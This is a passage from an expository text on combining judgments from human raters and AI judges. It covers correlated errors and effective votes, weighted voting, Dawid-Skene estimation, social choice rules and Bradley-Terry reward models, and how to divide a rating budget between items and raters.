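This example illustrates what the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. Independence is more plausible when we consider only items on which the voters face the same circumstances, such as the same misleading claim, but in some of those circumstances most voters will be wrong. An alternative theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann drops the requirement that voters be right more often than not in all circumstances. It requires only that circumstances that help voters to a given degree are at least as common as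 circumstances that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups then still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. The example with false claims violates even this weaker condition because no items help the judges by exactly as much as the false claims mislead them, so the panel can get worse as it grows.

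Correlation can also help, if the errors tend to fall on different items. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example with three voters. One is always wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each independently right 90% of the time. The voters' average accuracy is 60%, yet the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters with the same average accuracy. If all three agree, they must be wrong, because one of them always is. Real judges' errors, however, are much more likely to overlap than to fall on different items.

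### Effective votes

The usual measure of what a correlated panel is worth comes from the variance of an average. Suppose k votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains k individual variances, plus k(k − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1) r).

An average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

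m = k / (1 + (k − 1) r).

This m is the number of *effective votes*. Nine votes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent votes. As k grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of votes is worth more than two independent ones.

| Votes (k) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
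| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The correlation has to be measured between the judges' errors. Two very accurate judges will give the same verdict on nearly every item because both are right, and that agreement does not make either redundant.

Statisticians knew of such limits long before AI judges existed. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyses sources whose errors are jointly normal and finds that the upper bounds on their combined precision tend to be remarkably low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the survey-sampling formula above to panels of AI judges and finds that nine judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

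Kohli notes that the formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs, but for a plain average of votes with equal variance, the mean correlation is enough. For example, if nine judges form three independent groups of three and the members of each group always vote alike, nine of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0. The mean is then 0.25, and the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3, the number of independent groups. The ceiling of 1/r is less general because it assumes that new judges are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones. A tenth judge from a new, independent group would add more than the formula predicts from the old mean.

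The number of effective votes does not determine how often the majority is right. In the copying example, the votes are identical on half the items and unrelated on the rest, so the correlation is 0.5 and the nine voters have 1.8 effective votes. In the example with false claims, the correlation is 0.49, which also gives 1.8. But the majority is right 80% of the time in the first example and 71% in the second. The majority's accuracy depends on whether the voters share errors by chance, as when they copy someone who is usually right, or because certain items mislead most of them.

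The formula also leaves out any bias b that all the judges share on every item, because correlation measures only how errors vary together around their averages. As with repeated ratings from one judge, averaging does not remove such a bias. The expected squared error of the panel's average score is

b² + (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1) r),

and more judges reduce only the second term, down to a floor of rσ². If the judges instead favour long answers, their bias differs from item to item, and it will appear in the correlation if someone measures their errors against correct scores. A panel whose members have the same taste for length is still no cure for it.

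### Giving better judges more weight

Condorcet assumed that voters are equally accurate. Real judges differ in accuracy, and adding a weaker judge can make a majority vote less accurate. Shapley and Grofman consider three independent voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. Their majority is right 67.3% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member. If the weakest voter were right 65% of the time instead, the majority would be right 71.9% of the time, which is more often than the best member.

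With independent voters of known accuracy, the best rule is a weighted vote. If a voter who is right with probability p chooses option A, and the two options started out equally likely, the odds that A is correct are p to 1 − p. Independent votes multiply these odds, so their logarithms add up. Each vote should therefore have the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the option with the larger total wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. A voter at 50% gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so that a vote for A counts as evidence for B. If one option is more likely from the start, the logarithm of its prior odds goes into the total like another vote.

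In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong voter alone. The weights are about 2.20 for each strong voter and 0.41 for each weak one, so the weak voters cannot outvote the strong ones when the strong ones agree, and the majority of the weak voters decides when the strong ones disagree. This rule is right 92.7% of the time, and the weak voters help only because their votes don't affect the result on most items.

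The same reasoning applies to choices between more than two labels. With K labels and a judge whose errors fall equally often on each wrong one, the weight becomes ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With three labels, a judge who is right only 40% of the time has a positive weight, because random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Equally accurate judges get equal weights, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this result to justify plain majority voting over repeated answers from a single model. That justification still assumes that errors in the repeated answers are independent.

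In practice, someone has to estimate the accuracies, and the weights are sensitive to errors in those estimates. A judge who gets 80 of 100 labelled items right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere between 72% and 88%, which corresponds to weights between 0.9 and 2.0. A judge who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, and would overrule everybody else because of just five items. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich study a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can never exceed 0.5, but it cannot take full advantage of a single excellent judge. They also show that no rule for setting weights from such samples is best for every possible set of true accuracies.

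### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Often there are no labelled items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem in patient records, where several doctors might record a fact differently and nobody knew the true value. Their method estimates the true labels and the judges' error rates together, using only the votes.

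For each judge, it keeps a table of errors that contains the chance of every possible verdict for every true label. It starts by treating the majority labels as true and counts how often each judge gives each verdict on items with each label. It then uses these tables to recalculate the probability of every label for every item. For item i, the probability that the true label is c is proportional to

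π_c × θ_1(c, v_i1) × θ_2(c, v_i2) × …,

where π_c is the overall share of items with label c, v_ij is judge j's verdict on item i, and θ_j(c, v) is the chance that judge j gives verdict v when the true label is c. The next round fills in the tables again, with each item now counting partly towards each label according to these probabilities. The two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

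Suppose three judges, A, B and C, label 200 outputs as good or bad, and the majority calls 100 good and 100 bad. In each group of 100, all three judges agree on 49 outputs, C alone dissents on 33, and A and B each dissent alone on 9. We would expect these counts if A and B were right 90% of the time and C 60%, but the method is not given these accuracies.

A and B each match the majority label 91% of the time, and C matches it 67% of the time. C's table therefore has 67 "good" and 33 "bad" verdicts for outputs labelled good, and the reverse for outputs labelled bad. These accuracy figures are too high because each judge's own vote helped decide the majority. If A and B call an output good and C calls it bad, the odds that it is good are now (0.91/0.09) × (0.91/0.09) × (0.33/0.67), or about 50 to 1. If A and C call it good and B calls it bad, A's and B's votes cancel out and the odds are only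 0.67 to 0.33, or about 2 to 1.

Using these probabilities instead of the majority labels lowers the estimates to 90.1% for A and B and 61.5% for C. After another round they are 90.0% and 60.3%, and they settle at 90% and 60%. The table shows the resulting probability that the majority label is correct.

| Votes | Outputs per hundred | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 49 | 99.5% | 99.2% |
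| C alone dissents | 33 | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| A or B alone dissents | 18 | 67% | 60% |

A simple count treats every two-to-one vote alike. The Dawid-Skene method estimates how likely each verdict is to be correct. Some two-to-one verdicts are almost certainly right, while others are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so these estimates would help a team decide which outputs to check by hand.

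It can also overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example in which the first of two categories applies to 20% of items. Two mediocre annotators choose the first category and a better one chooses the second. The first category has most of the votes but a probability of only 11%. This is partly because it is rare, but its probability would still be only 34% if the categories were equally common.

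The full table of errors is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it can distinguish an uninformative judge from a biased one. If a judge chooses the first category 90% of the time whatever the correct label is, their verdict cancels out of the calculation. A judge who rejects many good outputs but never accepts a bad one may have low overall accuracy, but any output they accept must be good.

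### How a correlated bloc misleads the method

The Dawid-Skene calculation multiplies the judges' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Under this assumption, verdicts can be correlated because the judges are all responding to the true label, but not for any other reason. Difficult items are enough to violate it. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which annotators had to mark names and tended to miss the same hard ones.

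Suppose the team in the previous example adds two more judges that always give the same verdict as C, perhaps because they are the same model under other names. C and its copies now have three of the five votes, so the majority label is always C's verdict and is right 60% of the time. Measured against these labels, C and its copies score 100%, while A and B score 58%, the rate at which each agrees with C. The next step therefore gives C's verdicts a probability of 100%, and further rounds change nothing. Adding the two copies has reduced the accuracy of the final labels from 92% to 60%.

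A different starting point would not solve the problem, because the method assumes that errors are independent, and under that assumption the false conclusion fits the votes better than the true one. Three poor judges with independent errors would almost never agree on all 200 outputs, whereas three perfect judges always would.

Even with correct error tables, the method would overcount identical votes. A vote from C should multiply the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The method counts the three identical votes separately and multiplies the odds by 1.5³, about 3.4, so it assigns a probability of 77% when the evidence supports only 60%. Real judges are rarely exact copies, so the error is usually smaller. With Kohli's nine AI judges, the method's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points below that of majority vote on one dataset, 0.8 points above it on another, and within 0.1 points of it on the other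 two.

Shapley and Grofman suggest treating a correlated bloc as a single voter whose accuracy is that of the bloc's internal decision. In the example, C and its copies would share one vote, and the labels would again be 92% right. When the correlations are less clear-cut, one can estimate how the judges' errors vary together and give less weight to judges whose errors are highly correlated. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule as one of its baselines for combining AI judges' scores.

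Their rule estimates the errors from items with human labels, and it is hard to do without some outside information of this kind. Judges who always agree may be copying one another or may all be right, and the team cannot tell which from their votes alone. If the team checked 20 outputs by hand and found that C was wrong on about eight, it would have good reason to reject the method's certainty. This remedy requires a correct label, which many questions about model outputs do not have.

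## The theory of combining preferences when there is no right answer

If six of ten raters prefer a short answer and four prefer a detailed one, nobody has made a mistake. A hundred more raters would only measure the split more precisely. Methods for correcting rater errors can do harm here. Suppose the two answers appear in random order and the same four raters always choose the detailed one. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each rater's accuracy from the votes alone, would treat the majority's taste as the truth and estimate that these four are always wrong. It would then count their votes for the detailed answer as evidence for the short one.

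A rule for combining preferences determines how much each person's preference counts. Majority vote gives everyone the same weight however strongly they feel, while averaging scores gives more weight to people with strong feelings and to people who tend to use the ends of the scale. Social choice theory studies the rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision and the consequences of choosing each one.

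### Majorities, Borda scores and cycles

The simplest rule, majority comparison, counts how many voters prefer each of two options. An option that wins this vote against every other option is a *Condorcet winner*. The *Borda count* uses each voter's whole ranking. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

These rules can disagree even in a small group. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets two points from each of the first two voters and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red therefore wins the Borda count, but blue is the Condorcet winner because three of the five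 voters put it first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this result counterintuitive, but it is defensible, since two voters rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. However, the rankings don't show whether those two voters hate blue or barely mind it.

Red's victory also depends on green being available, even though green cannot win because every voter prefers red to it. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two under either rule. Similarly, adding a weak third model to a comparison could reverse the order of the two best.

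Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. If blue's three supporters pretend to prefer green to red, the scores become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so blue wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the open problems for systems that learn how to combine preferences. A crowd worker paid by the item has little reason to misreport a preference, but someone with a stake in the result might do so.

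Majority comparisons have a different problem because they can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green, Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. No colour beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda count gives each colour 3 points, so they tie.

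If there is no Condorcet winner and no vote is tied, the majorities must contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that a cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner. If Ana, Bob and Carla all liked yellow best, yellow would be the Condorcet winner and the other three colours would still form a cycle below it.

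How often cycles occur depends on what people disagree about. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, with only three raters, the chance of finding a cycle somewhere approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, though a cycle among any three particular answers may still be unlikely. Some disagreements cannot produce a cycle. Suppose each rater has an ideal length for an answer and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences of this kind are called single-peaked. With an odd number of raters, the favourite answer of the rater with the middle ideal beats every other answer. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the two datasets of chatbot answers discussed earlier, so many real disagreements may have roughly this form.

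A cycle can also come from noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) attributes cycles in an AI judge's comparisons to random errors. If a judge compared three equally good answers by tossing a coin for each pair, it would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so it makes sense to repeat the comparisons before concluding that tastes conflict.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits what any rule for combining rankings can do. It applies when a finite group of voters each rank the same three or more options, and the rule must turn every possible set of their rankings into one complete collective ranking without cycles. Arrow added two conditions. If all voters prefer A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective order of A and B must also depend only on how each voter orders those two options, a condition known as *independence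 of irrelevant alternatives*. The only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count violates independence, as the green option showed. Majority comparison satisfies independence but can produce cycles.

Arrow's theorem applies to fewer cases than its reputation suggests. With only two options, majority vote meets all the theorem's conditions, so the theorem isn't a problem for a panel that compares a single pair of answers. The theorem also covers only rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, discusses one way around this, which is to use a rule that works only for single-peaked preferences. Rules that use the strength of people's preferences or that choose at random aren't covered either. Even where the theorem does apply, it doesn't imply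 that all rules are equally bad. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that, in practice, a rule for combining rankings has to relax independence, which leaves many reasonable rules to choose from.

The choice of voting rule can decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

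| Rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, so the rule ignores the narrowest one, A over B | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules, so anyone who picks the rule after seeing the votes can pick the winner. This is a good reason to choose the rule before collecting ratings.

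### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with mixed tastes

Evaluation projects usually ask raters for comparisons instead of full rankings. They pool the comparisons from many raters and fit one score r per option with the Bradley-Terry model. As before, the chance that a rater prefers option *a* to option *b* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), or σ(r_a − r_b). Public leaderboards fit such scores, and so do the reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on people's preferences. Because the model has one scale for all raters, it can only treat disagreement between them as chance.

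Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters have different tastes, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda counts.

The proof is short. Let p_ab be the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*. The best-fitting scores are those at which the likelihood of the data stops rising when any one score changes slightly. For every option *a*, this requires

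Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ p_ab,

where both sums run over all the other options *b*. The right side is *a*'s Borda count, expressed as shares of the raters. The left side is the count that the model predicts.

If *a* has a higher Borda count than *b*, it must also have a higher fitted score. If its score were no higher, the model would predict that *a* does no better than *b* against any third option and wins at most half of their direct comparisons, so *a*'s predicted count could not exceed *b*'s. That is impossible, because the predicted counts equal the real ones and *a*'s real count is higher.

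Applied to the five voters, the best fit ranks red above blue.

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first colour | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fitted probabilities are wrong for every pair, but their totals match those of the actual shares. Red's two probabilities, 82% and 58%, add up to 140%, as do its actual shares of 100% and 40%.

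If the pooled votes followed the model exactly, the majority order and the Borda order would be identical, and the theorem would be no cause for concern. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted order matches the order of average benefit if differences between raters act as the same kind of random noise on every option. These orders can differ when some options divide people more than others do.

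The theorem assumes that the project draws pairs uniformly at random, that it has unlimited data, and that each option's score can take any value. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the fitted scores depend on which pairs are in the dataset. For example, if nobody had compared blue with green, the fit for the five voters would put blue first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites earlier work showing that the best fit can contradict a unanimous preference when the scores must be a linear function of an answer's features. A real reward model meets none of the three conditions exactly, so the Borda count approximates what it learns.

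### Why one label per pair seems to solve the problem

Xiao and colleagues proved what looks like the opposite result. If each pair of options has exactly one label, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites both findings.

Both results are correct, and both follow from the equation above. With one label per pair, every share p_ab is either 0 or 1, so an option's Borda count is simply the number of comparisons it won. An option that won them all must come first. (Strictly speaking, its best-fitting score is then infinite, but a small penalty on large scores fixes that without changing the order.)

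However, this option is the Condorcet winner of the labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner of the population. Suppose a project labels each of the three colour pairs once, each time asking one of the five voters at random. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the other two with probability 0.6. Blue, the voters' Condorcet winner, therefore wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36. Red wins both of its own with probability 0.4, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. The theorem holds for every set of labels that has a winner, but the fit ranks blue first only 36% of the time.

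Dong and colleagues also point out that a reward model must give the same score to answers with the same internal representation. One label on each of a thousand similar pairs can therefore act like a thousand labels on a single pair. If raters split 60 to 40 across those pairs, the model learns from a share of 0.6, and the result is again close to the Borda count.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour of single labels largely incidental, because developers use one rater per comparison to save money. For projects with several ratings per pair, they suggest taking the majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The fit then ranks options by how many majority comparisons they win, which is known as the Copeland rule, and the five voters get blue. However, a vote of 51 to 49 then has the same effect as a unanimous one, so a team that pays for many ratings per item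 and trains on majority labels discards much of the information it paid for.

### Strength of preference

Switching from Borda to majority rule would not help a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns from their votes not to mention the grant.

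Suppose 80% of the students are well off and would rate the advice 8 out of 10 if it leaves out the grant and 7 if it mentions it, while the rest would rate it 2 without the grant and 9 with it. A majority vote would leave the grant out, 80 to 20, and so would the Borda count, which gives the same result as a majority vote when there are only two options. The average rating is higher when the advice mentions the grant, at 7.4 compared with 6.8.

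No analysis of the votes can recover how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose half the raters gain 3 points from an answer compared with its rival and half lose 1. The vote is 50-50, as it would be if half gained 1 and half lost 3, although the answer is better on average in the first case and worse in the second. A developer who cares about strength of preference has to ask raters for it, for example by collecting ratings or letting them choose between a slight and a significant preference. Even then, one rater's 9 may mean the same as another's 7, and people can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

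### Reporting the distribution or the groups

An evaluator can avoid some of these choices by publishing the label distribution. Readers can then see that a 60-40 item is contested and apply their own rule. But estimating the distribution takes more than one rating per item, and the distribution mixes real differences of opinion with careless ratings. Someone also still has to decide which model to release, and they may give that decision less thought than the evaluator would have.

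A chatbot could in principle reproduce the distribution of raters' preferences in its answers. If three raters in five prefer one answer, Xiao and colleagues suggest giving that answer 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. This would give 52% of users the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the chatbot always gave the majority's answer. But each member of the minority would get their preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never. With more than two options, the shares can match every pairwise vote only if the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model.

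Reporting results separately for each group of raters would show who disagrees as well as how many. In the Pell Grant example, separate averages for the two income groups would make the problem obvious. But choosing the groups is difficult. A report by age and gender would hide the split by income, and people within a group can disagree as much as people in different groups. Small groups also give noisy results. If two groups have 20 raters each, and each group is evenly split on whether to approve, the difference between their approval rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be chance. Checking many groups makes it more likely that at least one such gap will appear by chance.

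### Protecting the worst-off group

A worst-off-group rule computes each group's average score for every option and chooses the option whose lowest group average is highest. In the Pell Grant example, the lowest group average is 2 without the grant and 7 with it, so the rule favours including the grant. It would do so even if low-income students were only 5% of users, although the overall average would then be higher without the grant (7.7 against 7.1). The rule protects groups however small they are, but it may accept a loss for nearly everyone to secure a small gain for a few.

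It is also sensitive to measurement. If one group habitually rates everything two points lower, it will often count as worst off, and its preferences will then decide the result. When the averages are noisy, the lowest one also tends to come from a group whose ratings were low by chance, particularly a small group. Whoever defines the groups has a lot of power over the outcome.

In a related method that needs no groups, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, then ranked answers by a point near the bottom of that distribution. An answer that some raters would strongly dislike therefore ranks low even if its average score is high. The training data mixed comparisons judged by helpfulness with comparisons judged by harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers,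 an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The better of the two models using the low-point ranking did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

The improvement came from the cautious ranking. Without it, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The experiment is also an easy case, because the conflict was between two written criteria and GPT-3.5 had relabelled half the data to sharpen it. Disagreement between people may be harder to predict. On the chatbot preferences described earlier, similar models were only slightly better than chance at identifying the pairs on which raters seriously disagreed.

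### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a rule that may choose at random. For each pair of options, take the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, and write these margins in a table M. A *lottery* π gives each option a probability. It is a *maximal lottery* if

πᵀ M π′ ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′,

which means that when one draws an option from each lottery and puts the two to a vote, the expected margin never favours the rival.

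If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so it chooses blue for the five voters. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it chooses each colour with probability 1/3. Among the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery then gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C, which won the Borda count, 1/11. Each option has an expected margin of zero against this lottery.

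The rule needs only pairwise comparisons, the form most preference data already takes, and a computer can find the lottery efficiently. Adding green to the colour vote doesn't change the winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also prove that an existing family of training methods, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates maximal lotteries. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* reports that this penalty improves the formal properties of maximal lotteries, but that the Borda count still fails key requirements when the penalty is added.

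Random choice is less of a drawback for a chatbot, which already varies its answers, than for a leaderboard or a gold label, where users expect the same votes to give the same result. A more serious drawback is that minorities get nothing under this rule when there is a Condorcet winner. Red has the support of two voters in five but gets a probability of zero, and the low-income students would still not hear about the Pell Grant.

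*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) studies rules that aim to represent groups in proportion to their size. An adjustable setting moves these rules towards the majority's choice, but they are guaranteed to follow a consistent majority ranking only as the setting approaches infinity, where the minority no longer gets a proportional share.

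## Simulations of how many items and how many raters to use

Ratings cost money. A team that can afford 1,000 of them might collect one on each of 1,000 outputs, or ten on each of 100. With N items and K ratings per item, the total is N × K, so on a fixed budget, raising K means lowering N. Published advice on the split conflicts. One proof shows that a single rating per item is best, while some simulation studies recommend more than ten. Much of the conflict arises because people want to measure different things.

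### The variance of a mean score

The simplest thing to measure is a model's average score over all the prompts its users might send. The score that rater j gives item i is

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij,

where μ is the average the team wants, a_i is the gap between item i's own average and μ, and e_ij is the gap between this particular rating and the item's average. The variance of a is the *between-item variance*, σ_b². The variance of e is the *within-item variance*, σ_w², which covers both real differences of opinion and slips.

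The team's result averages N values of a, which contributes a variance of σ_b²/N. It also averages N × K values of e, which contributes σ_w²/(N × K). If the team draws items and raters independently, the two add up:

Var(mean) = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × K).

For a fixed budget B, N is B/K, and the formula becomes

Var(mean) = (K σ_b² + σ_w²)/B.

For a fixed total number of ratings, the variance of the mean rises with the number of ratings per item (K) whenever items differ at all, so one rating per item is best for estimating a mean, however much the raters disagree. This is because rating a new item samples both a new item and a new opinion, while rating the same item again samples only a new opinion.

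With a between-item variance of 0.5, a within-item variance of 1.5 and 1,000 ratings, the standard errors are:

| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.081 |

With ten ratings per item, the team would need 3,250 ratings to match the precision of 1,000 items rated once each. The same formula applies when comparing two models on the same prompts, with y as the difference between their scores.

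### When repeat ratings are worth buying

If the team has only 200 test cases, one rating on each gives a standard error of 0.1. Using the other 800 ratings to rate each case four more times lowers it to 0.063, but no number of repeats would bring it below 0.05, because the 200 cases are only a sample of what users ask. If the team cares only about those 200 cases, the between-item term disappears and the standard error with five ratings each is 0.039.

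Items can also be expensive. If preparing an item costs as much as c ratings, the variance is lowest at

K = √(c σ_w²/σ_b²).

With the variances above, an item that costs as much as 12 ratings should be rated 6 times. A medical case that a physician has to write could easily cost that much, while chatbot answers to logged prompts cost almost nothing.

The advice also changes if the target is the label distribution of each item. On an item that splits the population 60 to 40, the share measured from K raters has a standard error of √(0.24/K), or 22 percentage points for five raters, 15 for ten and 5 for a hundred. Rating more items doesn't help with this one. (The share of "unsafe" ratings over all items together is just a mean, so single ratings are best for that.)

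Single ratings can even favour the wrong model. In the earlier example, where raters split 60-40, a model that always gives the majority label matches a random rater more often than a model that reproduces the split, so it looks better. With ten ratings and ten responses from each model, the average gap between the model's share and the raters' share is about 0.17 for the model that reproduces the split and 0.40 for the model that always gives the majority label.

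### One label per item for picking the better model

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to choose between two binary classifiers, such as AI judges that pick answer A or answer B. A team buys a fixed number of human labels, takes the majority label on each item, and picks the classifier that matches more of these majorities. Dorner and Hardt proved that, for a large enough budget, buying one label per item gives the team the best chance of picking the better classifier.

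Suppose raters are right 70% of the time. Wrong labels favour the worse of two classifiers, so the gap in accuracy measured against single labels is only 40% of its true size (0.7 − 0.3). A majority of three raters is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the measured gap to 57% of its true size, making it 1.42 times as large. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items, with one rater each, reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is a bigger improvement. If raters are right with probability q, majority voting enlarges the measured gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q). This cannot exceed 1.5, so labelling more items is better than taking a majority of three at any level of rater accuracy.

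This comparison is only suggestive. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the chance of an unlikely average shrinks as a sample grows, and covers only sufficiently large budgets. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact chances for more than four billion combinations of settings, and single labels were consistently best.

Labelling more items once each, instead of fewer items several times, can bring only a modest benefit. If two classifiers are independently right 80% and 81% of the time, and raters are right 80% of the time, one label on each of 1,500 items identifies the better classifier with a probability of about 65%. Three labels on each of 500 items do so with a probability of about 61%, so neither design is reliable for so small a gap.

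The theorem depends on several assumptions. Raters label independently, and on every item they are right more often than wrong. The "right" label is therefore whatever most of the rater population would choose, and the 40% in a 60-40 split count as mistaken. Unlabelled items cost nothing. Labels must be at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right, and their accuracy must not vary much more from item to item in the second group than in the first.

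The condition about where raters make their mistakes is the most likely to cause trouble. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 12% of items and the worse one alone on 10%, but labels are only 60% accurate on the first group and 80% accurate on the second. With one label per item, the better classifier's expected lead is 0.2 × 12 − 0.6 × 10, or −3.6 points, and labeling more items once each makes choosing the worse classifier more certain. With 101 labels per item, nearly all majorities are right and the better classifier leads by about 1.5 points. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a worse classifier trained on part of the test set. An AI judge that shares the raters' tendency to accept fluent but false answers could have the same advantage.

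They also make an exception for teams that need to know how accurate a classifier is, not just which of two is better. A classifier that is right 90% of the time will match labels that are 80% accurate only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The theorem does not cover more than two labels or adaptive schemes. An adaptive scheme, such as collecting a third label only when the first two disagree, could make repeat labels more competitive.

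### Stable rankings of translation systems

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the same advice, based on resampling real ratings. In the data, 15 systems translated 181 English documents into German, and 13 translated them into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, which a formula converted into scores. Three translators rated every system's version of each document, so the team could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

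To compare designs, the team took pairs of simulated studies and checked whether every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study had the same direction in the second. The *stable ranking probability* is the share of pairs that pass this check. The team chose this strict measure because many systems were far apart in quality, and these easy comparisons dominated the usual correlation measures.

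Studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents. If anything, the way stability was measured makes this result more convincing. A study that finds no significant differences automatically counts as stable, which should favor designs with fewer documents because they have less statistical power.

More documents seem to help because much of the disagreement between translators on individual documents averages out. Rank correlation is 1 when two people put the systems in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For Chinese, pairs of translators had an average rank correlation of 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. For German, the values were 0.40 and 0.69. Having the same person rate every system's version of a document also made a large difference, roughly doubling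 stability for German compared with unrestricted assignment.

Riley and colleagues had three ratings per item, so they could compare one rating only with two, and we cannot tell from their data what ten or fifty would do. A stable ranking can also be incorrect. The raters were experts who did this work regularly, and the team warns that the advice may not carry over to non-experts.

### Measures that need many raters

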